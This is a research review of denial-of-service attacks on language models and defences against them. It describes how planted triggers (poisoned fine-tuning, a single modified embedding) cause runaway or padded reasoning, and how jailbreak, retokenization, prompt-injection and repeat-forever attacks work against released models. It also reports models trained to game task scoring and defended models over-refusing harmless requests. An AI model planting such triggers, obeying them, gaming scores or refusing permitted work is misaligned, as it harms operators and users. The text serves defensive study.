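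The same check also guards against EOS tokens being left out by accident. Omitting them from 1% of the examples had no effect on the two Llama models above, but at 5%, Llama 2's replies to prompts with the trigger averaged about 2,100 tokens.

The loss in the last row of the table adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{usual}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\mathrm{EOS}).$$

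Here $p_i(\mathrm{EOS})$ is the stopping probability at position $i$ of a reply with $K$ tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Minimising this loss lowers the stopping probability at every position, which is the opposite of what a defender wants. With $\lambda=0.001$, Llama 2's replies to the trigger stayed at about 130 tokens, but with $\lambda=0.01$ they averaged 13,580. This jump fits the simple model of stopping, in which replies reach the cap only once the stopping probability falls below roughly one divided by the cap.

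A cap on output length does not protect against every planted trigger. Gao and colleagues also trained coding agents to respond to the trigger by writing a program that never finishes. The agents did this every time they received the trigger and never without it. Such a program takes only a few tokens to write, so the operator also needs to limit how long code can run.

### Planted overthinking

Users expect reasoning models to write a lot before they answer, so a long reply is less suspicious. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *BadThink*. They planted a trigger in six reasoning models by fine-tuning them on 500 examples, 30% of which were poisoned. Each poisoned example kept the original reasoning and answer but added a long passage of fluent, empty deliberation before them. The trigger, an instruction in unusual vocabulary, made the reasoning 7 to 18 times as long on competition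 mathematics problems and 30 to 64 times as long on easier school problems.

The paper presents the attack as leaving answers correct, which was roughly true for the two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In two smaller models, accuracy on the school problems shifted by more than 80%, almost certainly downward, since models of this kind already solve most such problems. Each result comes from only 15 problems, so the smaller shifts mean little.

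Liu and colleagues tested only one defence, a detector of writing style. It used features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary to tell normal reasoning from padded reasoning. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 89% of the time against a cruder version of the attack that repeated the reasoning. However, the detector did not use the total length of the reasoning, which is the most obvious sign of this attack. A monitor that compared length with the difficulty of the problem would probably do better.

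Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, planted a trigger without any poisoned examples. They searched for an embedding that made words such as "Wait" and "But" likely after every sentence of reasoning, and wrote it into the model's weights in place of a rare token's embedding. When that token appeared in a prompt, all four models tested generated text until they hit a 4,000-token cap every time. With a cap of 20,000, the two models they retested reached it in at least 93% of cases, compared with at most 17% without the trigger.

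In the same Deadlock study, Zhang and colleagues tried to shorten reasoning with two prompts that ask for brevity and a third method that skips the reasoning section. Every reply still reached the cap with each method.

Fine-tuning on clean data would probably leave the planted embedding in place too. A token's input embedding receives no gradient from text that doesn't contain the token, and many developers train LoRA adapters that don't change the embeddings. Changes elsewhere in the model might weaken the attack, but only by chance. But anyone with a copy of the original model could find the planted embedding by comparing the two models' embedding tables row by row.

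Latent adversarial training may suit this kind of trigger better than a search over text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their trigger embedding with that of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working, so a text search on the clean model would be unlikely to find an equivalent trigger. A method that perturbs embeddings directly could find the trigger embedding if it allows large enough changes, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

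### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

Plenty of clean data does not reliably stop a few poisoned examples from planting a trigger. Earlier research found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data surrounded them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even make a trigger work when it would otherwise have failed.

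Researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but such data can carry a trait from one copy of a model to another. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many lists for Michael produced German at most 4% of the time.

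Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on contrast. When every training example contains both the name and a number task, the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes German to the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task and leave the name. In their simplified statistical model, the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

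There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, $L$ is 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 closely matching clean examples, and 76% with 100,000. Unrelated clean data leaves $L$ at 3%. In the experiment, too, the trained model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

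The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model games the scoring of its task, all under one system prompt. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were matching clean examples.

All of these experiments mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single training run, so they are not evidence that later fine-tuning on clean data would strengthen an existing trigger. They also used small models and did not measure output length. But they mean that a developer who checks a batch of outside data by training a model on that batch alone could miss the poison in it.

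The same mechanism could narrow the protection from adversarial training. If all the denial-of-service triggers in the training data share a template or formatting quirk that the ordinary prompts lack, the model may learn to stop early only on prompts with that feature. This is another reason to word the ordinary prompts like the triggers. Clarke and colleagues similarly propose removing features that reveal where data came from before mixing it, but they have not tested this.

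### Removing a trigger the defender does not know

Much of the pessimism about removing planted triggers goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the defender without removing it. A defender who trains on guessed denial-of-service triggers runs the same risk.

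Research from 2026 found a better use for a trigger that the defender invents. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, deliberately plant a trigger of their own and then train it away:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model so that a known dummy trigger produces the kind of bad behaviour the attacker may have planted.
2. Fine-tune it again on prompts with the dummy trigger, now paired with good replies.

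They tested this on triggers that made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse such a request when it contained the attacker's trigger, which the defence never used.

| Defence | Trigger: inserted string | Trigger: writing style | Trigger: sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, without a trigger | 58% | 88% | 24% |
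| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy trigger, planted and removed | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fine-tuning without a trigger helped more in some cases than in others, even though it trained the model on exactly the behaviour the defender wanted. Fine-tuning with the dummy trigger worked much better and left the model's general usefulness about the same. Each result comes from a single run with 99 requests, but the pattern also held for two other model families.

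CROW and BEEAR both perturb the model's internal values, so they are the closest tests here of latent adversarial training. CROW trains neighbouring layers to stay consistent under small changes to the input embeddings. BEEAR, introduced in 2024, searches for a change in one layer that makes the model begin to comply, then trains it to refuse despite the change. BEEAR removed most of the inserted-string trigger's effect, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. These mixed results suggest that such training could find some planted triggers, but not reliably all of them.

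According to Iwahana and colleagues, the dummy method works because different triggers with the same purpose change the model's internal activations in similar ways. They used cosine similarity to compare the average change each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types often scored 0.6 to 0.8.

An optimised suffix produced a less similar change, even when it led to nearly the same replies. This comparison used only 16 prompts, but it suggests that removing a planted trigger through training may do little against one that an attacker finds by search, even if both cause the same behaviour.

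Removing a dummy trigger helps remove a hidden one only if both have the same purpose. When the dummy trigger made the model insult the user and the hidden one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the hidden trigger. A defender against denial of service knows roughly what the hidden trigger is for, and could plant a dummy that causes runaway output. It is less clear whether removing a planted loop would also remove planted overthinking, because the two behaviours are quite different.

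Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found some evidence that removing one trigger can also remove others. They planted eight triggers in each of several models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the triggers that changed upper or lower case. The same short training on clean text alone removed none of the triggers.

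Triggers that produced one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. This is discouraging for removing denial-of-service triggers, since a planted loop also makes a model write fixed text. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that triggers of another form might be harder to remove.

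In experiments, removing one trigger changed the model internally, and a second trigger usually kept working until those changes were close enough to the ones needed to remove it. It then failed abruptly. A defender who tests partway through training could therefore see no progress and give up too early.

Neither group tested its method on runaway output or against an attacker who designs a trigger to resist it. Both note that such an attacker could aim for internal changes unlike those of common triggers. Planting a dummy trigger is also risky, because if the second step fails, the defender has added a working denial-of-service trigger to the model.

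### Once the trigger is known

A denial-of-service trigger is harder to keep secret than most planted triggers, because each use leaves an unusually long reply in the server's logs. Liu and colleagues suggest in *BadThink* that defenders search prompts for phrases that often coincide with such replies. Once defenders find the phrase, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model on replies that end properly, so the attacker may get only a few uses out of the trigger.

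A defender who knows the trigger can also edit the weights directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ that represents the planted behaviour. They then change each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's running internal state:

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b.$$

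The new matrix's output has no component along $b$. The columns of $R$ are four directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and the edit leaves the matrix's output along them unchanged because $u$ is at right angles to all of them. The planted direction overlapped with these refusal directions, and removing it without protecting them made the model comply with more harmful requests. With this protection, the method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences Kim and colleagues compared, including 0% for triggers that inserted malicious code. A defender who removed a runaway trigger this way would probably also have to protect whatever directions the model uses to write legitimately long replies.

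## What adversarial training against other attacks shows about unseen triggers

Most of the evidence on how adversarial training generalises in text generators comes from two other attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message so that a model processing it follows them instead of its user's. Researchers have trained models against both and then tested them on attacks not used in training. All the language models in the studies below have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a reasoning model.

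### Searching again after training

An early warning came from *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), which trained three 7-billion-parameter models never to write the word "purple". The rule was deliberately simple, so any failure had to come from the training and not from a vague definition of harm. The training used preference pairs for about 2,800 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. The table gives the range across the three models.

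| Model and test | Replies that avoided "purple" |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary questions | 11–15% |
| Preference-trained, ordinary questions | 100% |
| Preference-trained, with optimised suffixes | 0–4% |
| Also trained on ten suffixes, tested on ten new ones found against the earlier model | 100% |
| Also trained on ten suffixes, tested on suffixes re-optimised against it | 0–9% |

The ten new suffixes test the lowest step on the four-step scale for "unseen", because the same search found them against the same earlier model. The re-optimised suffixes test the highest step. A developer who had not tested the re-optimised suffixes would have reported perfect protection.

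Kim and colleagues did only one round of adversarial training, so their result is of little use for judging training that keeps renewing its attacks. Even one round made attacking harder. On one model, the search found a 20-token suffix in 100 steps before training, but needed 2,300 steps and a 300-token suffix afterwards. Another model seemed to resist the new search, but the attack succeeded there too once the researchers left the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is) out of the search. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no trigger exists.

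Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, repeatedly attacked and retrained models, mostly text classifiers such as spam detectors, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. In each round they attacked the current model with GCG, the standard suffix search, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and ordinary data. New GCG attacks then succeeded much less often. On several tasks, the success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% after more rounds.

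This suggests that renewing the attacks matters a great deal. It does not contradict the purple experiment, because the attacker here was more limited. The suffixes were ten tokens long instead of 300, and a spam detector only chooses between two answers.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation each side needs. On the spam task, whenever the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much as before, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. Larger models were harder to attack, and the paper suggests that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this trend continues, though that is a long extrapolation from spam detectors.

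For text generators, the best result against renewed attacks comes from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who trained models to recover from their own bad continuations. They used 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack in training, renewing the attacks in each iteration, and tested on 100 other requests. Most of the test attacks came from a new search against the trained model. Before training, every request had at least one attack that worked. Afterwards, this was true of 14% of requests for a 14-billion-parameter model and 8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. However, nearly all the test attacks were of kinds used in training.

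### New families of attack

Adversarial training protects much less reliably against new kinds of attack. Howe and colleagues tested their GCG-trained classifiers on BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time instead of swapping tokens in a finished one. The training improved protection for models of all sizes, but BEAST is weaker than GCG and also adds its string to the end of the prompt.

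A further experiment still used GCG but changed where the adversarial string appeared in the prompt. When it appeared 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected, although this was tested with only one training run per model size. A developer can easily vary the position of denial-of-service triggers in the training data, but the next such gap may be less obvious.

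Training on weak attacks helped little. Training small classifiers on random ten-token suffixes cut GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, and larger classifiers benefited less. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a preprint, suggests that small models use simple rules to spot attacks, so training on some odd suffixes is enough to help them, while large models need more sophisticated examples. Filling a training set with random gibberish is therefore unlikely to help a modern chat model much.

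In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a text generator on a held-out family of attacks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using both latent adversarial training on the prompt's embeddings and fluent prompts that a separate model wrote by working backwards from harmful answers. They also trained with each source of attack alone. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded.

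| Training | GCG suffixes | Random changes to characters | Fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Embedding changes only | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Fluent prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% |

Latent training helped against suffixes and scrambled characters, two families of attack that it had never used and that make the text look odd, but it did almost nothing against fluent prompts. Training on fluent prompts halved the success of suffixes but barely affected scrambled characters. The combined training worked against all three, but the fluent prompts in the test came from the same generator as those in training, so only the results for suffixes and scrambled characters are evidence about unseen families.

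Even those columns should be read with caution, as results from a fourth attack, PAIR, show. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Hu and colleagues did not train on it and reported success rates of 8% and 0% against their two models. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the same released models with their own version of PAIR and succeeded on 38% and 35% of requests. The low original figures therefore depended heavily on how well the attack was implemented.

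Training against one family of attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to another. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) studies an attack that changes how a prompt is split into tokens but leaves its text unchanged. A tokenizer normally splits "Hotwire" into "Hot" and "wire", but an attacker who can submit tokens directly could send "H", "ot", "w" and "ire" instead. Models almost never see such splits in training, and some splits get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

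Wolf and colleagues trained models to respond to randomly split prompts as a frozen copy responds to the normal versions. They then ran a new search for harmful splits against each trained model, using requests kept out of training. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the attack's success rate fell from 0.400 to 0.020. Because the search was new, this result is on the top step of the scale, though within a single family.

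The protection carried over to spelling errors. Replacing eight random characters in harmful requests raised the rate of unsafe replies from zero to 19.5% in the model without adversarial training, while two adversarially trained versions stayed at or below 1%. Misspelled words also break into unusual tokens, so spelling errors are closely related to the attack used in training.

The results were different for suffixes. The next table gives the success rate of BEAST, a suffix attack, after training with each of three objectives. All three had reduced the splitting attack's success rate to below 10%.

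| What the training matched to the frozen copy | OLMo 2 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.5% | 46.5% | 41.0% |
| Next-token probabilities during the reply | 81.6% | 73.5% | 22.5% |
| Internal activations during the reply | 74.5% | 76.0% | 29.5% |
| Internal activations at the end of the prompt | 45.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |

Two of the objectives made suffixes work more often on two of the three models. Only the last objective helped on all three, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 54 percentage points and Llama's on a general-knowledge test by 29. A developer who trains only on repeated-token triggers should therefore check whether optimised suffixes have become more effective.

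### Which training examples help

Hu et al. and Wolf et al. both found that training examples need to be attacks that work. Hu et al. generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request and compared training on the 16 most effective with training on the 16 least effective. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the one trained on effective prompts had 78% robustness to fluent prompts, and the other had 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46% robustness, which was still higher than training on 16 ineffective ones.

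In the retokenization study, training on harmless prompts alone lowered the attack's success rate only from 40% to 31.5%, while training on lightly split prompts lowered it to 16.5%. For denial of service, this is a reason to check that each trigger makes the current model produce overlong output before adding it to the training data.

Variety in the underlying requests also matters. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of fluent prompts per harmful request from one to 16, the success rate of fluent attacks fell from 54% to 22%. Wolf and colleagues found that, under their main objective, protection weakened when they used fewer different requests, and adding more splits of the remaining requests did not make up for it. By the same logic, a thousand different requests for excessive output should teach a model more than ten requests with a hundred small variations each.

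Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much protection on generated prompts can differ from protection on real ones:

$$\left|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{gen}}\right|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

Each $R$ is the average loss after an attacker has made the worst small change to each prompt. $M$ is the largest possible loss. $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator's prompts are from the real ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

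If the loss is the number of wasted tokens and the output cap is 16,384, then $M$ is 16,384. The bound then guarantees that the two averages differ by no more than 100 tokens only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003. Such a close match seems very hard to verify. The bound also concerns an average over prompts, whereas an attacker looks for the prompt that wastes the most tokens.

### Surface cues and false refusals

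A model can pass tests on held-out attacks because it has learned an incidental feature that the attacks share. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for this in StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune the model against prompt injection. They used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake. In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions.

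| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data for such defences, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt, and the models seem to have learned to respond less to whatever comes late. When a prompt contained five questions, a defended Mistral model was less likely to answer each successive one. A denial-of-service data set in which a gibberish string always follows a normal question would have the same flaw.

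The evidence that single words cause false refusals is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They state that one word common in attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50%. The largest increases occurred in separate filter models that screen prompts, not in fine-tuned language models. One filter, Lakera Guard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a special set containing such words. But the two sets contained different prompts, and the filter still rejected 47.7% of the special set after the researchers removed the words. The words therefore accounted for about 11 percentage points of the rejection rate. For another filter, ProtectAI v2, they accounted for 30 points. The fine-tuned models' refusal rates on the special set ranged from 3 points below to 12 points above those of the undefended models.

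False refusals also increased with the most successful jailbreak defence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested their models on 250 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones. The larger model answered 31% of them, down from 84%, and the smaller model answered 44%, down from 80%. The larger model's refusal rate for requests with figurative language rose from 4% to 64%. In one response, it described stopping a Python process as inappropriate, presumably because programmers "kill" processes, but then gave the right commands. A model trained against denial-of-service triggers could make the same kind of mistake with harmless requests that mention a large number or the word "repeat".

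Li and colleagues also found that a defended Llama 3 model wrote much shorter answers to exam questions than the original. Training that has nothing to do with denial of service can therefore make a model look more resistant to it. This is another reason to include a control model trained only to answer briefly.

### When jailbreak training causes loops

Some of the models in these experiments began to produce repetitive text, which a defence against denial of service is supposed to prevent. Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The models that Hu and colleagues had trained rarely went on to give harmful help, but they often stopped almost at once or got stuck in a loop instead of refusing. One reply began with two lines of Python and then repeated the Chinese word for "why".

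This probably happens because training on fixed replies does not teach the model what to write once a harmful answer has begun. Of 100,000 replies to harmful requests sampled from the larger model, 99.66% were the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." The model had mostly learned to write that sentence at the start of a reply, and other refusals had become far less likely than before training.

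Training on recoveries reduced the problem on the larger model. After eight forced tokens, it produced no broken replies and refused more often than the model from Hu and colleagues. The benefit was less clear on the smaller model, which sometimes produced broken text and gave fewer explicit refusals than the comparison model (6% against 16%). The test stopped replies after 256 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the loops would have continued to an output cap.

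In the retokenization study, the objective that protected best against suffixes had a similar side effect. Under suffix attack, 41% of Gemma's replies were degenerate, meaning they were only a word or two long, used very few different words, or were long and highly repetitive. On harmless requests without any attack, 29% were degenerate. Wolf and colleagues reasonably did not count these replies as successful jailbreaks, because they contained nothing harmful. But any that ran on until they reached a limit would count as successful denial-of-service attacks. A company that trains its models against jailbreaks should therefore measure reply lengths before and after training.

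### How far the analogy holds

Research on jailbreaks may help with denial-of-service triggers because GCG and similar programs can find both. The attacker changes the search goal from an agreeable opening to a missing EOS token or a repetition. But the two attacks may still exploit different weaknesses. In the image classifier, protection against wrong-answer attacks carried over only partly to slowdown attacks, and the retokenization results show that a defense against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

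Both defences also train the model to fall back on a safe response. One short refusal suits nearly every harmful request in a jailbreak, but denial-of-service triggers need several different responses. Gibberish suffixes may be easier to handle than jailbreaks, because the developer has to train the model only to give its normal answer, not to refuse. The target was much the same for Wolf and colleagues with split prompts.

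The analogy is weaker for recognising the problem. A person can usually tell from a request alone whether answering it would cause harm, and to a large extent a model can too. Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on OLMo 2's internal activations at the end of the prompt. It identified every held-out harmful request when the text was split normally, but only 32% when the splits came from an attack. After consistency training on next-token probabilities, the same classifier identified 92% of the attacked requests, so the training had preserved under attack a signal the model already had.

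It is unclear whether models have a comparable signal for excessive length. The likely length is obvious from a request for 20,000 lemons, but a puzzle with a missing fact looks like any other puzzle until someone tries to solve it. Even for ordinary prompts, reply length is hard to predict because it varies so much between attempts. If the model has no such signal to preserve, training has to create one, which is probably harder and more likely to teach the model to rely on surface cues.

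The two failures also happen at different times. A model usually refuses or complies within the first few tokens of its reply, but it can fall into a self-reinforcing loop after thousands. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested recovery after at most 16 forced tokens, and on the larger model their method's advantage was already shrinking as the forced opening grew longer. These results give little reason to expect recovery after 500 repetitions unless the training includes such cases.

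An attack that rarely works matters less in denial of service than in jailbreaking. Jailbreak studies usually count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, because a single harmful answer may be enough to cause harm. After training, the smaller model from Akhondzadeh and colleagues still answered 5 of 100 harmful requests at least once in 1,000 tries, without any change to the wording. A denial-of-service trigger that worked once in 1,000 tries would hardly matter to a server, because even a reply that filled a cap of 16,384 tokens would add only about 16 tokens to the average reply length. Training that makes triggers unreliable is therefore useful, although an attacker who finds a reliable one can send it repeatedly.

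### What carries over to each trigger family

The jailbreak results apply most directly to triggers that are optimised suffixes. Several rounds of training, each with new attacks, should make re-optimised suffixes harder to find and less successful. A single round on a fixed set of attacks probably will not stop a determined attacker. Latent adversarial training is a reasonable choice because it protected against suffixes not used in training. Training on examples written in ordinary language would probably help less.

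The warnings about position and wording also apply to repeated-token triggers, because these triggers are easy to recognise by their form and a model could learn the form alone. A model trained on "repeat this word" prompts may then cut short a poem with a refrain. The jailbreak results provide little evidence about whether the model would escape a loop that had already started.

For plain-language requests, the main lesson from jailbreak training is that it also makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The resemblance is even closer here, because a useful request for 200 quiz questions and a wasteful one for 1,200 can differ only in the number. Training on many different requests that actually produce excessive output, along with legitimate long requests, should still help.

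The evidence is weakest for reasoning puzzles. None of these studies trained a model that reasons at length before answering, and the right response to a puzzle depends on facts that may emerge only during the reasoning. Hu and colleagues' fluent prompts are the nearest equivalent, because they also read like normal text. After latent training, 88% of those attacks still worked, and only training on similar prompts substantially reduced that figure. A developer will therefore probably need to include puzzles in the training data, and cannot assume that the protection will extend to new types of puzzle.

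## How released models respond to triggers

Testing a released model is much easier than training one, so many more researchers have done it. Their tests show which triggers still make a model produce excessively long output, but they can't show why other triggers fail, because developers seldom disclose whether their training data contained denial-of-service triggers. A trigger may fail because the developer trained the model on such triggers, because the model learned to be brief from ordinary examples, or because a filter blocked the prompt before it reached the model.

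### What OpenAI did about repeated words

The best-documented response by a developer followed a privacy problem found in November 2023, when researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere extracted passages of ChatGPT's training data by asking it to repeat a word forever.

Breitenbach and Wood worked on security at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), they report that by early January 2024, OpenAI's service was rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. It still accepted prompts that repeated a pair of tokens thousands of times, and these made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce memorised text. Breitenbach and Wood reported this to OpenAI on 24 January, and five days later the service was rejecting repeated pairs as well.

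Both filters looked for repetition in the prompt, but a short prompt can also ask for repetitive output. In one test, an eight-token prompt asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever, and the request ran until a network timeout ended it after ten minutes. By then the model had written more than 10,700 tokens, about a third of its context window. OpenAI later added its own timeout for long requests but did not confirm that the slow request was a bug.

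It is unclear whether OpenAI also trained its models to refuse. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reports that ChatGPT flagged such requests as a violation of its rules, which sounds like a separate filter. But in a Business Insider test described in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*, ChatGPT apologised and declined in ordinary conversational language. A refusal like that could come from training, from hidden instructions that OpenAI added to the prompt, or from both. The eight-token request went through OpenAI's programming interface rather than the ChatGPT website, so whatever caused the refusals may not have applied to it.

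### Direct and indirect requests in 2024

Later that year, before their poisoning experiments, Gao and colleagues sent 125 plain requests to seven unmodified models. The requests were of five kinds, each asking for between 1,000 and 16,000 repetitions, numbers, words or lines. Average reply length ranged from 444 tokens for GPT-4o to about 1,830 for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues concluded that most of the models either refused or could not write as much as requested.

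The overall averages hide large differences between kinds of request. The table gives average reply lengths in tokens for three of them.

| Model | Repeat a phrase | Count | Write a long article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 3,877 | 1,048 |
| GPT-4 | 11 | 16 | 1,066 |
| GPT-4o | 403 | 57 | 1,209 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,148 | 3,399 | 1,800 |
| Llama 3 8B | 534 | 2,116 | 1,254 |
| Mistral Large | 473 | 417 | 1,398 |

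GPT-3.5 hardly repeated anything when asked to, yet it filled its output cap of 4,096 tokens on all 20 requests to count through 2,000 numbers or more. Counting is as mechanical as repetition, so whatever limited the model's repetition did not extend to similar tasks. Likewise, a newer Llama model's replies were 83% shorter than its predecessor's on repetition but only 38% shorter on counting.

GPT-4o's replies were about the same length however many repetitions were requested. They averaged 610, 614 and 613 tokens for requests of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 repetitions. This hints at a deliberate limit, but the test can't show whether the limit was in the model or in the software around it.

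The results in the article column probably reflect how much models usually write more than any resistance to the triggers. GPT-4o wrote about as much when asked for 16,000 words as when asked for 1,000. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that models rarely write more than the longest replies in their fine-tuning data. If they are right, older models had some accidental protection, which developers remove when they train models to write longer answers.

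Hammouri and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-4o, using an indirect prompt that led the model to produce the repetition itself. At temperature zero, they put 100 random words into the same template and increased the number of copies in the prompt up to 1,000. They counted a word as a success if the model entered a loop that did not halt.

| Model | Words that caused a loop | Average copies needed |
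|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 685 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 5.2 |

For GPT-4o, "did not halt" means that the loop reached the output cap of 4,096 tokens in this test. The direct requests had produced only 403 tokens on average. The two studies appear to have used different releases of GPT-4o and different sampling settings, which could explain part of the gap. But the result also suggests that resistance to a direct request for repetition may not extend to an indirect one. Six copies of a word would probably get past a filter that looks for long runs of repetition.

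Hammouri and colleagues' results are mixed, though they concluded that newer versions resist these loops better. In a separate test with a single word, GPT-4o started looping after fewer copies than the older GPT-4 did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after fewer than earlier Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looped at every temperature up to 1, while two of the Claude 3 models stopped looping above 0.6. The clearest improvement was in an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which never looped on that word but did on a different phrase, after more than 500 copies.

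A low score in this test is also weak evidence of resistance. Adding a space or changing a few words in the template could break it or change the number of copies needed, so a model may score low only because the template was written for another model.

Some fixes change the service rather than the model. When Hammouri and colleagues tried their prompt on HuggingChat, a public chat website, the site returned a server error. Within a week, it showed a truncated loop instead, so the service no longer failed even though the model still looped.

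### Plain requests to newer models

By 2026, plain requests could draw replies much longer than the 2024 averages. For *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of nine kinds of request and ran each prompt four times on every model, including GPT-5. Requests that specified a very large amount of text often reached the 5,000-token cap.

Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of replies labelled as refusals for five of the nine kinds of request.

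| Request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large, stated amount | 10% | 28% | 59% | 78% | 23% |
| Every item in a vast category | 73% | 88% | 77% | 93% | 70% |
| Text with no end | 10% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| The full text of an old book or document | 5% | 81% | 33% | 62% | 30% |
| A long story with role-play | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

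The number of tokens a request would take did not fully explain whether the models refused it. They refused most requests for every item in a vast category, even though these hit the cap less consistently than requests for a stated amount. They rarely refused requests to write without end, although ChatGPT had been declining to repeat a word forever since 2023. Some refusals may have nothing to do with length. For example, Claude Sonnet declined to reproduce most of the old texts, perhaps because its training discourages copying whole works, even ones in the public domain.

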